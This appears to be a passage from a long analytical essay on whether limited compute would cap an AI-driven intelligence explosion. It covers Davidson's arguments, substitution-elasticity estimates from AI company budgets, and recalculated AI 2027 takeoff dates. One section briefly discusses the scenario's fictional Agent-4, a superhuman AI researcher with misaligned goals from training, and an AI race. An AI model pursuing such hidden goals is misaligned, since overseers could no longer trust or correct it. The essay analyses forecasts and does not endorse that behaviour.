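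Davidson also offers an extreme case. Infinitely many AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment, so in principle labour can replace compute completely. He accepts that this is infeasible in practice. The AI researchers would themselves run on chips, and working through a computation by reasoning takes far more compute than running it.

### Smarter researchers and cheaper experiments

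Factory data describe what happens when a firm adds workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and think faster. Davidson expects compute to limit those gains less than it limits the gains from adding workers. He points to the takeoff forecast's small survey, with its roughly sixfold gap between a workforce of the best researchers and one of median researchers.

Extra intelligence helps against a ceiling only if it improves research taste, which works like extra K. Thinking faster, or doing the work of several ordinary researchers, only adds to L.

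The survey also does not refute a ceiling of 5. Its sixfold gain is relative to a workforce of median researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the gain over today's mixed workforce at 2.5. A sceptic could accept that estimate and still think superhuman researchers would add only another factor of two.

Davidson's point that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs is potentially much more damaging to the economic argument. If the scarce input is experiments rather than compute itself, K grows along with L. A tenfold gain in efficiency would raise a ceiling from 5 to 50. Since doubling both inputs doubles Y, an r above 1 would be enough for an explosion, whatever the value of sigma.

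One objection is that useful experiments may have to be near-frontier ones. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs. He also claims that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade without slowing algorithmic progress.

In a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson says one of the main cruxes is whether the important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones or can be seen only with a lot of compute. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss the same problem in Forethought's episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Their examples are the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each input. The episode's description presents both as breakthroughs whose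 benefits appear only at large scale, which would be a problem for AI researchers who have only enough compute for small experiments.

### Whether a low ceiling is believable

Davidson also argues that the ceilings are implausibly low. A ceiling of 5 means that trillions of superintelligent researchers, put to work today, could make software progress at most five times faster. Davidson finds any maximum below 10 implausible and has some doubts about anything below 30. He bases this on his own thinking and on discussions with AI researchers about what so much labour could do, such as running smaller experiments and optimising every layer of the software. A washing machine factory has few comparable options, so he expects manufacturing data to overstate the bottleneck.

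This is mostly intuition, and Forethought's interviews showed that intuitions vary widely among people who work in the field. Davidson himself says a sceptic could reasonably "bite the bullet" and argue that the maximum speed is low.

Another argument against a low ceiling is historical. The formula treats labour and compute symmetrically, so with a sigma of 0.7 and equal weights, unlimited compute would make today's researchers only five times faster. If sigma were that low, extra chips should be losing their value for research, because experiment compute has been growing three- to fourfold a year on Epoch AI's figures, faster than research staff. Yet companies still want more. This is only suggestive, because companies also buy chips to train models and serve customers. A sceptic can also again count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, and by that measure the input may hardly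 have grown.

Davidson's inference from the maximum speed to rho also depends on equal weights. If compute had a weight of one third, a ceiling of 10 would correspond to a sigma of about 0.68, slightly below the manufacturing figure. One can therefore agree both with Davidson that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and with Erdil and Barnett that sigma is about 0.7.

Davidson's remaining reply is that AI can be improved in several ways, and only one of them has to avoid the limit. The production function describes a single process that stalls when either input runs short. He suggests that progress might instead come from extrapolating from small experiments, designing much better ones, building better scaffolding or having AI generate useful training data. If one of these supplies a tenth of today's progress and AI researchers can speed it up 200-fold, overall progress would be at least twenty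 times faster than today, even if everything else stopped.

Davidson's logic is fine, but he has no evidence that such a route exists. An approach that supplies a tenth of today's progress might run out of easy discoveries long before it produced several orders of magnitude of improvement. Even scaffolding has to be tested by running models, and the tests take more compute when the tasks are long.

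### Davidson's range and his probability

Davidson thinks rho for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a sigma between 0.83 and 1. The Eth and Davidson paper assumed a rho of 0, which he now considers probably a little too high. He says the exact value within this range matters little while total research labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, but a great deal once it passes about 100,000 times.

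That seems generous. At 1,000 times the labour, research goes 10 times as fast with a rho of −0.2 and 32 times as fast with a rho of 0. Work that takes four months at the faster speed would take about a year at the slower one.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10 to 40%, and calls the numbers very tentative. He defines such an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. If software has recently contributed a factor of about 3.2 a year, that would require about ten years of progress at that pace in less than one.

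A ceiling of 5 rules this out, and a ceiling of 32 permits the necessary speed but perhaps not for long enough. With an r of 2 and no fall in the compute needed per experiment, progress would slow to today's pace after about a thousandfold gain, a hundredth of the threshold. Davidson's probability therefore depends on experiments that need less compute, a rho very close to zero, or a higher r.

Even if fixed compute put no ceiling on progress, progress might still slow down. An automatically generated summary posted with Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) describes a calculation with a sigma of 1 and a weight on compute of about two thirds. Labour then has a weight of about one third, so holding compute fixed cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below 1. More researchers would always help, but each round of progress would come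 more slowly than the last.

Davidson wasn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagreed much about how likely an intelligence explosion is. Erdil and Barnett call one unlikely, which is consistent with a 10 to 40% chance. The practical difference is that Davidson thinks the chance is high enough to prepare for.

### The argument in 2026

Sceptics were still making versions of the argument in 2026. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises a September essay by the technologist Ramez Naam, who argued that because of diminishing returns, faster AI progress would need exponentially more compute and money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* had drawn a similar conclusion in June from Anthropic's report on how much of its code its AI now writes. Neither argument includes an estimate of how well AI researchers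 can substitute for chips, so both restate the objection more than they strengthen it.

Economists have also built possible bottlenecks into models of the whole feedback loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that progress can accelerate for a time without accelerating forever. If AI capabilities and experiment compute are strong complements, further improvements in AI contribute less and less to finding new algorithms. For example, in the production function with a sigma of 0.7 and equal weights, 1% more labour speeds up research by 0.5% today, but by only 0.12% once labour has grown a hundredfold. A bottleneck might therefore let an explosion begin but weaken it later.

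Even with a low sigma, the ceiling on research output can rise as AI learns to do more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which still need people. It uses a sigma of 0.61, lower than the manufacturing estimate. With half the tasks automated, unlimited AI labour could raise research output to about six times what the human staff would produce alone. With 90% automated, the limit is about 370 times. A self-sustaining explosion occurs in 49% of the paper's simulations.

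But this ceiling is set by people, so automating every task would remove it and leave any ceiling set by chips in place. Tadepalli says his model covers only the compute used to run AI researchers and can't be used to determine whether a shortage of experiment compute would prevent an explosion.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent assessment, calls the evidence on compute mixed. Its coauthors include Davidson and Eth as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They read the limited data as suggesting that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but they don't know whether experiments do. Small runs may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers already extrapolate from very small scales and could get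 better at it.

This is more cautious than Davidson's note from the year before, where he wrote that experiments that need less compute remove the basis for the sceptical argument. Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu's point that better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck by themselves, though they still list several ways round it, including research that needs no experiments. They also want governments to consider making AI companies report how far a lack of compute limits their progress, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

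## What a speed limit does to the AI 2027 dates

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. A limit on research speed would delay superintelligence, and the takeoff forecast's figures are enough to estimate by how much. The recalculated dates below are illustrations, not forecasts.

### How long each step takes

Suppose human researchers would need T years to get from one milestone to the next, and the progress multiplier rises from m0 to m1 on the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify only that the rise is exponential. If every equal portion of the work raises the multiplier by the same factor, the step takes

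T × (1/m0 − 1/m1) / ln(m1/m0) years

The step from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher takes 0.40 years, given that T is 4 years and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. The next two steps take 0.30 and 0.16 years.

The simulation's medians are almost the same, except that its first is 0.3 rather than 0.40. This is partly because the simulation includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, which reduces the 0.40 to about 0.34. If the multiplier rose exponentially with calendar time instead, the second and third steps would take only 0.19 and 0.11 years, which fits the published figures much less well.

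### The dates under different limits

Now suppose the multiplier follows the forecast until it reaches a cap, then stays there. The table counts from the middle of March 2027.

| Cap on the multiplier | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | Artificial superintelligence | Whole takeoff, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | August 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 | 0.85 |
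| 1,000 | August 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 | 0.86 |
| 250 | August 2027 | November 2027 | April 2028 | 1.1 |
| 100 | August 2027 | December 2027 | November 2028 | 1.7 |
| 32 | August 2027 | March 2028 | early 2031 | 4.0 |
| 10 | September 2027 | mid-2029 | early 2039 | 12 |
| 6 | November 2027 | early 2031 | late 2046 | 20 |

A very high cap on the multiplier hardly changes the dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine the multiplier eventually reaching a million, but they say the story would be basically the same if it levelled off at 1,000. The arithmetic supports this, since a cap of 1,000 adds about three days.

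Low caps matter a great deal, mostly because of the last step, which accounts for 95 of the 118 years of human research in the forecast. That step is the fastest without a cap, but at a cap of 32 it takes three of the four years.

The manufacturing estimate implies a cap of roughly 6, and the lower end of Davidson's preferred range for rho implies a cap of 32. So even his range, which is fairly favourable to an intelligence explosion, runs from a four-year takeoff to one with no delay.

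### The rho that each milestone needs

The formula for the ceiling also gives the lowest rho at which each milestone's multiplier is possible. With equal weights, this lowest rho is −ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the multiplier.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Lowest rho | Sigma | Labour needed if rho is 0, relative to the human staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | −0.43 | 0.70 | 25 times |
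| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | −0.22 | 0.82 | 625 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | −0.13 | 0.89 | 62,500 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | −0.09 | 0.92 | 4 million times |

The manufacturing estimate of sigma is just high enough to allow the superhuman coder's multiplier and too low for the others. The highest estimate Davidson had heard of from economists, a rho of −0.15, would allow the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier but not the next one.

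These minimum values are lenient, because research at each value would need unlimited labour to reach the multiplier. Superhuman AI researchers are, by definition, thirty times as numerous as the human staff and thirty times as fast, so they provide 900 times the labour. If that were their only advantage, a 25-fold speed-up would need a rho of about −0.03.

The definition of the superintelligent AI researcher includes the same two factors of thirty, which together multiply labour by 900. A multiplier of 250 would take 62,500 times the labour even with a rho of 0, where there is no ceiling. So removing the ceiling wouldn't be enough to produce the later multipliers, which depend on better research.

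The lowest rho that allows a multiplier of 2,000 also depends on the weight given to compute. It is −0.14 if the weight is one third and −0.05 if the weight is two thirds.

### How far to trust the recalculated dates

The human-only times are medians of very wide distributions, though Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end for the last step, a million years, is probably too high. If all three times were at the lower ends of their intervals, the takeoff would last only about a year even with a cap of 6. A long takeoff therefore requires both a low cap and a lot of remaining work.

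The arithmetic also leaves out the 15% chance that the first step takes no time. This makes little difference when the cap is low, because skipping the first step would shorten a twenty-year takeoff by about eight months.

A hard cap is also a simplification, because in the production function research slows down well before its speed reaches the ceiling. One way to soften the cap is to add a minimum time for experiments to the forecast's time for each piece of work. With a cap of C, this adds 118/C years in total. The takeoff then lasts 2.0 years with a cap of 100, 4.5 with a cap of 32 and 20.5 with a cap of 6, so the hard cap somewhat understates the delay.

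The most important objection, which the authors make themselves, is that better research taste would raise the ceiling. If so, a ceiling of 6 holds only for today's level of taste.

If taste improves as much as the forecast assumes, a ceiling that starts at 6 rises to about 11, then 108, then 865. The first increase comes from the survey answers, which imply that the best human researchers have about 1.8 times the taste of today's average workforce. The forecast multiplies that by 10 and then by 8. If research stays at this rising ceiling once it gets there, the takeoff lasts about 1.6 years instead of 20. A ceiling that starts at 32 and rises by the same factors never slows the forecast.

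The dates therefore depend at least as much on how far taste can improve as on rho. Someone who expects a takeoff of many years has to believe that AI researchers will soon run out of better experiments to choose. The evidence that they won't is the authors' small survey.

### More chips would raise the limit

A twenty-year takeoff on fixed hardware will not happen, because companies would buy more chips during those years. The speed limit rises in proportion to experiment compute, so a slow takeoff would come to depend on added hardware as well as better software.

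The scenario adds plenty of new hardware even within 2027. Dean forecasts the leading company's compute, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip of 2024, and the share that goes to experiments. In the last two columns of the table below, the ceilings start at 6 and 32 and rise in line with his figures. Speeds in those columns are relative to human researchers who have the chips of early 2027.

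| Quarter of 2027 | Company's compute (million H100s) | Share for experiments | Experiment compute (million H100s) | Multiplier in the compute forecast | Ceiling starting at 6 | Ceiling starting at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 14% | 1.0 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| Second | 9 | 21% | 1.9 | 10 | 12 | 62 |
| Third | 12 | 28% | 3.4 | 50 | 21 | 110 |
| Fourth | 15 | 35% | 5.3 | 2,000 | 32 | 171 |

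The scenario could go ahead as written until about the middle of the year under the lower ceiling, or into the autumn under the higher one. Both ceilings are far below the scenario's figure of 2,000 for the last quarter.

On a logarithmic scale, less than half of the growth in experiment compute over these quarters comes from new chips. The rest comes from moving chips to experiments from other uses, which a company can't keep doing for long. Once experiments use 35% of its compute, the company could at most roughly triple that share again, and only by giving up every other use.

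OpenBrain could also run more near-frontier experiments in this forecast, because it starts no new giant training runs in 2027. Its compute for experiments rises from about half of its training compute to 1.75 times its training compute. If the company scaled up its training runs, it would lose some of this gain.

Over a longer period, the growth of the company's total compute matters more. Dean projects that it will grow about 3.4-fold a year through 2027. If experiment compute kept growing at that rate from March 2027, a ceiling that started at 6 would give a takeoff of 2.6 years instead of 20, and one that started at 32 would give 1.5 years instead of 4. These figures leave out the direct benefit of training larger models on the new chips, which would shorten the takeoff further.

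That rate probably couldn't last. It combines 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI chips with a rising share for the leading company, which already has 15 to 20% of the total by the end of 2027. If experiment compute grew only as fast as the world's stock, the two takeoffs would last 3.5 and 1.8 years. Dean also expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow chip production growth after 2027, from about 65% a year to about 25%.

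So far, real companies' compute has grown at close to the rate Dean forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, after roughly quadrupling its compute in each year. Dean's forecast for the leading company averages 1 million over 2025 and 4 million over 2026. His estimate of how compute is divided among experiments and other uses has less support. He calls it a best guess, and it assumes the scenario's rapid AI progress.

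Growth much faster than this would be hard to finance. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and concludes that accelerating compute production would require dramatic economic changes.

### Which parts of the story depend on the limit

A speed limit would hardly affect when the superhuman coder arrives, because the AI systems that build the coder speed up research only modestly. In *AI 2027*, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, both below every cap in the table. If the coder arrived later, every date after that would be later too. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a note to the scenario that a later coder would also lengthen their takeoff forecast, because it would suggest that the remaining milestones are harder to reach.

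A low limit would also delay Agent-4 only slightly. This superhuman AI researcher appears in September 2027 in the story, and with a cap of 6 the recalculated date is November. The leaked evidence against Agent-4 and the committee's decision about whether to keep using it could therefore come at about the same time as in the story.

But the committee would have much longer to act than the two months it has in the "race" ending. With a fixed cap of 32, superintelligence is more than three years away, and even if compute grows 3.4-fold a year, it arrives in about September 2028. The leap from human-level research to superintelligence within 2027 depends more than any other part of the scenario on a high limit or a large improvement in taste.

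A limit on research speed would not slow the AI workers' thinking, so Agent-4's copies would still produce more work than people could check. Agent-4's misaligned goals come from the way OpenBrain trains it, so a longer takeoff would give the safety team more time but would not remove the misalignment.

The speed limit's largest effect would be on the value of a lead. In August 2027, the fictional Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 by then, so its lead is worth about four years of human research. The same lead would be worth more than 300 years at a multiplier of 2,000, but one year if the multiplier were capped at 6.

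Under a limit, chips would also matter more than having the better AI. DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, and it has half of OpenBrain's compute. If both companies had reached their ceilings and gave the same share of their chips to experiments, OpenBrain's research would go twice as fast because of its chips alone. Stealing a better model would help DeepCent less than it would without a limit, unless that model also chose better experiments. OpenBrain would gain more from taking over other companies' data centres, which the White House in the story has a contingency plan to do. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50% and multiply its ceiling by 2.5.

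## An estimate from the budgets of four AI companies

The length of the takeoff depends heavily on sigma, and the estimate that sceptics cite comes from data on factories. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure sigma in the AI industry, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek combined compute and staff in research between 2014 and 2024. One version of their analysis suggests that researchers can easily replace compute, and the other suggests that they can't replace it at all.

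### When progress would explode

Whitfill and Wu describe algorithmic progress with this equation:

dA/dt = theta × A^phi × F(K, L)^lambda

A is the quality of the algorithms, theta is a constant, and F is the research effort that the production function gives for experiment compute K and labour L. Phi measures how past progress affects new progress. If phi is below 1, each further proportional gain takes more effort than the last. Lambda is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working in parallel hinder each other.

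If AI researchers replace human ones, L grows with A while K stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu express the conditions for an explosion in terms of phi and lambda.

| Sigma | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | phi + lambda > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | phi + (1 − a) × lambda > 1 |
| Below 1 | phi > 1 |

Suppose phi is 0.4 and lambda is 0.9, which makes r, or lambda/(1 − phi), equal to 1.5. If sigma is above 1, the sum of phi and lambda is 1.3 and progress explodes. If sigma is 1 and the inputs have equal weight, only half of lambda counts, so the sum is 0.85 and progress slows down. If sigma is below 1, lambda doesn't count at all, which leaves 0.4, and progress also slows down.

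### Inferring sigma from what companies use

Sigma governs how far a company shifts towards compute as wages rise relative to its price. In logarithms, the relationship is a straight line:

ln(K/H) = sigma × ln(w/p) + constant

H is the number of human staff, w is their wage and p is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu fit this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and take the slope as sigma. They give each company its own constant, so the slope comes only from changes within companies over time.

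The data are rough. The staff numbers include people in operations and product roles. Whitfill and Wu take their best wage figures from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and fill the gaps with job postings and salary websites. They base compute prices on chip rental rates, partly guessing which chips each company used. For training compute, they add up Epoch AI's estimates for the models a company released each year. They have no separate data on research compute, so they assume it is always a third of training compute.

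In the second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This equals research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor x for how well researchers extrapolate from smaller runs. If runs a thousandth the size of the largest one are informative enough, x is 1,000. The value of x doesn't affect the estimate of sigma as long as it stays constant. In practice, this version adds training compute to the regression as another explanatory variable.

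The table gives both estimates of sigma, along with Whitfill and Wu's checks. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | Observations | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
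| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in labour cost | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Sigma can't be negative in the model, so −0.10 is effectively zero. At zero, more researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises, and even the fivefold multiplier of AI 2027's superhuman coder would be impossible. But when Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, the standard errors grow to 0.66 and 0.42. The estimate of −0.10 is then less than two standard errors below the manufacturing figure of 0.7.

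The estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold from the main result, though only about one standard error below 1, so Whitfill and Wu aren't quite right to call all the checks qualitatively similar to that result. Even so, with equal weights, a sigma of 0.89 puts the ceiling at roughly 300, which would delay superintelligence in the AI 2027 forecast by only a few months.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

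Both versions start from the fact that compute took a growing share of research spending and staff took a shrinking one. Compute was getting cheaper, so companies seem to have been switching to it from staff, as they would if the two were substitutes. But near-frontier experiments were getting more expensive because training runs were growing. If the real input is these experiments, companies were spending more on something they couldn't replace with staff.

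In an invented example, a company's staff grows tenfold over several years, its largest training run and its research compute both grow 1,000-fold, and compute gets ten times cheaper relative to wages. Compute per researcher has risen 100-fold after a tenfold fall in price, so sigma is 2 when the input is raw compute. But a near-frontier experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company can run the same number of these experiments as before, which is a tenth as many per researcher. That tenfold fall after a 100-fold rise in price means sigma is 0.5 when the input is near-frontier experiments.

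Actual growth rates give similar numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If compute gets a quarter cheaper each year relative to wages, the midpoints of these ranges imply a sigma of about 2.0 for raw compute and 0.75 for near-frontier experiments. The first is close to Whitfill and Wu's estimate, but the second is well above theirs.

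The gap arises because the model assumes that companies respond to larger training runs in the same way as to more expensive chips, since both raise the cost of an experiment. The regression estimates the two responses separately and takes sigma from the response to prices alone, so the growth of staff alongside larger training runs doesn't count towards sigma. With equal weights, a sigma of 0.75 would still limit the speed-up to a factor of about 8, which is a low ceiling but much higher than no speed-up at all.

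Whitfill and Wu offer a reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, but it changes it completely. The way they measure research compute weakens this test. They define it as a third of training compute, so once the regression holds training compute constant, the ratio of compute to staff can vary only with the number of staff. The result with training compute included therefore means that companies training models of a given size employed about the same number of people whatever the relative price of labour, and it provides no independent information about how many experiments those companies ran.

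### How companies divide their compute

The assumption that research compute is a third of training compute comes from a press report about OpenAI's 2024 budget, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. Epoch AI examined the same figures and concluded that no outsider knows how OpenAI separates the two categories. The $1 billion was also only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes the full cost was $2 billion, so it estimates OpenAI's research and development compute at $5 billion, plus $1.8 billion for running models.

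Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The estimates for all the final runs totaled about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used these disclosures to repeat the calculation. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison et al., 2026) used the developers' records to report the figures for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

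| Developer | Research and development compute | Share in final training runs | Other compute per unit of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% | 4.6 |

Whitfill and Wu's assumption would put 0.33 in the last column. But the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the compute outside final runs includes synthetic data and models that were never released, as well as experiments. Denain and Wu also warn that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so spending overstates the computation used for research. If OpenAI's other work used chips half as efficiently, final runs would account for about 18% of the computation instead of 9.6%.

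An error in the level of research compute makes the estimates wrong only if the ratio of research compute to final training compute changed over time. If OpenAI had always used nine times as much compute for research as for final training, the slope would be the same as if it had always used a third as much. The invented company shows how much a changing ratio matters. Its staff, compute prices and training runs change as before, and only its research compute differs.

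| Growth in research compute | Ratio to training compute | Sigma, raw compute | Sigma, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | Falls tenfold | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000-fold | Constant | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10,000-fold | Rises tenfold | 3 | 0 |

Some evidence suggests that the ratio does change. In their previous study, Morrison and colleagues found that development took about half of total compute, compared with 82% for Olmo 3. Development compute therefore rose from about 1 unit per unit of final training to 4.6. Olmo's developers are far smaller than OpenAI, and the Olmo 3 family includes reasoning models, which need more stages of training. Still, this is one of the few cases in which a developer has published the split for successive models.

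Nobody has published such a series for the four companies in the regression. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But the only breakdown that Cunningham and colleagues listed for a leading American company in September 2026 was the one from 2024. They found no data on the share of research budgets spent on running AI researchers.

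The weight on compute in the production function depends on the split between spending on compute and staff, which is also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* compares OpenAI's $1 billion for research compute with $700 million for salaries in 2024, which gives compute a share of 59%. When Ho and Whitfill include equity pay, leave out non-research staff and count more of the research budget, they get 75%. They use the midpoint, 67%. At a sigma of 0.7, raising the weight from 59% to 75% would lower the ceiling from 3.4 to 2.0.

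Dean's forecast for AI 2027 starts with experiments taking 4% of the leading company's compute in 2024. According to Epoch AI's figures, about two thirds of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and development other than final training runs. Even after subtracting synthetic data and unreleased models, which Dean counts separately, experiments probably took much more than 4%.

If so, OpenBrain would have fewer chips left to move to experiments. With new chips alone, its experiment compute would only roughly double between the first and last quarters of 2027, and a speed limit that started at 6 would end the year at about 13 instead of 32.

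### Whether near-frontier experiments have held back progress

In his note for Forethought, Davidson objects that the near-frontier argument "proves too much", because near-frontier experiments became scarcer for a decade and algorithmic progress did not slow. He thinks they became scarcer because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

The argument is strong against a sigma of zero. If sigma is zero, research effort can't grow faster than the number of near-frontier experiments, which Whitfill and Wu's assumption keeps constant. Constant effort produces steady progress only if phi is 1, meaning proportional improvements don't get harder to find. Otherwise progress would have slowed even without Davidson's decline. So anyone who accepts a sigma of zero has to believe either that phi is already at the edge of the range Whitfill and Wu consider implausible,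 or that algorithms improved for some other reason.

This argument is weaker against a moderately low sigma, because the number of researchers grew over the same decade. With a sigma of 0.75 and equal weights, ten times as many researchers running half as many near-frontier experiments would still produce about 56% more research effort, so such a bottleneck could get worse for years before becoming obvious.

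Davidson also counts experiments across the whole world, whereas companies keep many of their results to themselves. A company that spends a hundred times more on both training and experiments can run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before. The ratio of experiment spending to training spending within each leading company would then matter, but it is missing from the data.

The available data on past progress can't rule out a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill point out that researchers have only an average rate of algorithmic improvement for language models, not a detailed series, and that the evidence for a constant rate is weak.

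The trend that Davidson describes has since reversed at least once. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT until GPT-5. OpenAI's total compute kept growing, so it could run more experiments relative to the size of its new model. Ho and Whitfill think algorithmic progress may have accelerated around this time, but they attribute this to reasoning models. One episode isn't enough to tell whether reasoning models or the extra experiments caused any acceleration.

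Davidson also replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller runs, which would raise x. The historical estimates can't test this because they treat x as fixed. If AI researchers could learn as much from runs a tenth of the present size, x and the ceiling would both rise tenfold, even if sigma were zero. AI 2027's reliance on research taste partly assumes that this will happen.

### Proposals for experiments

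Ho and Whitfill think better statistics on past budgets would add little, and they propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group improves an algorithm. Random assignment would avoid a basic weakness of the company data, which is that firms choose their staff and compute together, in response to investors, new discoveries and many other things besides prices. Another experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

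They acknowledge some limits. Testing whether an algorithm works at the frontier requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. Even the results of a good experiment could be used in a flawed model. A trial with human teams could vary the ratio of researchers to compute by only perhaps a factor of ten, so applying its result to an intelligence explosion would still require a long extrapolation, as with the factory data.

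No such trial with research teams seems to have been published by early October 2026. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials. A year later, in a paper with Cunningham and other colleagues, they called their estimates inconclusive and still wanted AI companies to produce data, including from an experiment that randomises both labour and compute. They noted that this would be expensive and suggested using AI agents in place of human researchers.

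An easier option in the same paper is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could show a sigma of 0, at which doubling only the researchers would add nothing. But it would be hard to use a manager's guess to tell 0.7 from 1, because the gain from a doubling is almost the same at both values.

Work with AI agents has come closer to the proposed experiments. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI systems that improve other models, gives an agent a budget for generating data, training and evaluation. Researchers can change the budget while keeping everything else the same, but the proposed experiments also require varying the amount or quality of labour. *From Search to Research* (2026) varies both budget and labour quality, by giving models of different ability different research budgets to see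 whether more experiments can make up for a weaker model. But its agents look for signals that predict financial returns, so the results may not carry over to AI research.

*TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose and interpret experiments when each has 40 hours on a single H100 chip. A separate coding agent writes and runs the experiments, so coding skill matters less. This measures research taste directly, whereas *AI 2027* had to estimate it from a survey of its authors' friends. However, even Olmo 3, a small project by industry standards, took about 200,000 times as many chip-hours, so the test measures taste only in very small experiments.

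Data from agents are hard to interpret without random assignment, even when they are plentiful. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs when the agent and model were held fixed. The correlation fell to 0.12 among runs that used more than three quarters of the budget. The paper cautions that narrowing the sample can produce the same decline, so the drop does not necessarily show that extra compute loses its value. It also cautions that an agent may use more compute because its search is already going well.

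## How much past progress came from algorithms and how much from compute

Without a reliable measurement of sigma, forecasters also argue from the history of AI. If better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as larger training runs, as *AI 2027* supposes, a company that stopped enlarging its training runs could still expect about half its old pace of progress, even before AI did any of the research. Estimates of the share that came from algorithms are very uncertain, but most central estimates are close to half. These estimates are much weaker evidence about a compute bottleneck, because experiment compute was growing throughout the period they cover.

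### How researchers separate the two

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed for a fixed result, because they can't observe it directly. The simplest method is to choose a test score and find successive models that reached it with less compute.

The other method uses data from many models to estimate how performance depends on both training compute and release date. Suppose scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and by 5 points a year among models trained with the same compute. A year of algorithmic progress then raises scores as much as multiplying training compute by about 3.2 (the square root of 10).

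"Algorithms" here means everything that improved models apart from extra training compute, including better data. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure technology's contribution to growth, as whatever the measured inputs can't explain.

The effects of algorithms and compute are hard to separate, mainly because companies trained larger models almost every year while also improving their methods. A statistical fit can therefore easily attribute gains from one to the other.

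### From threefold to tenfold a year

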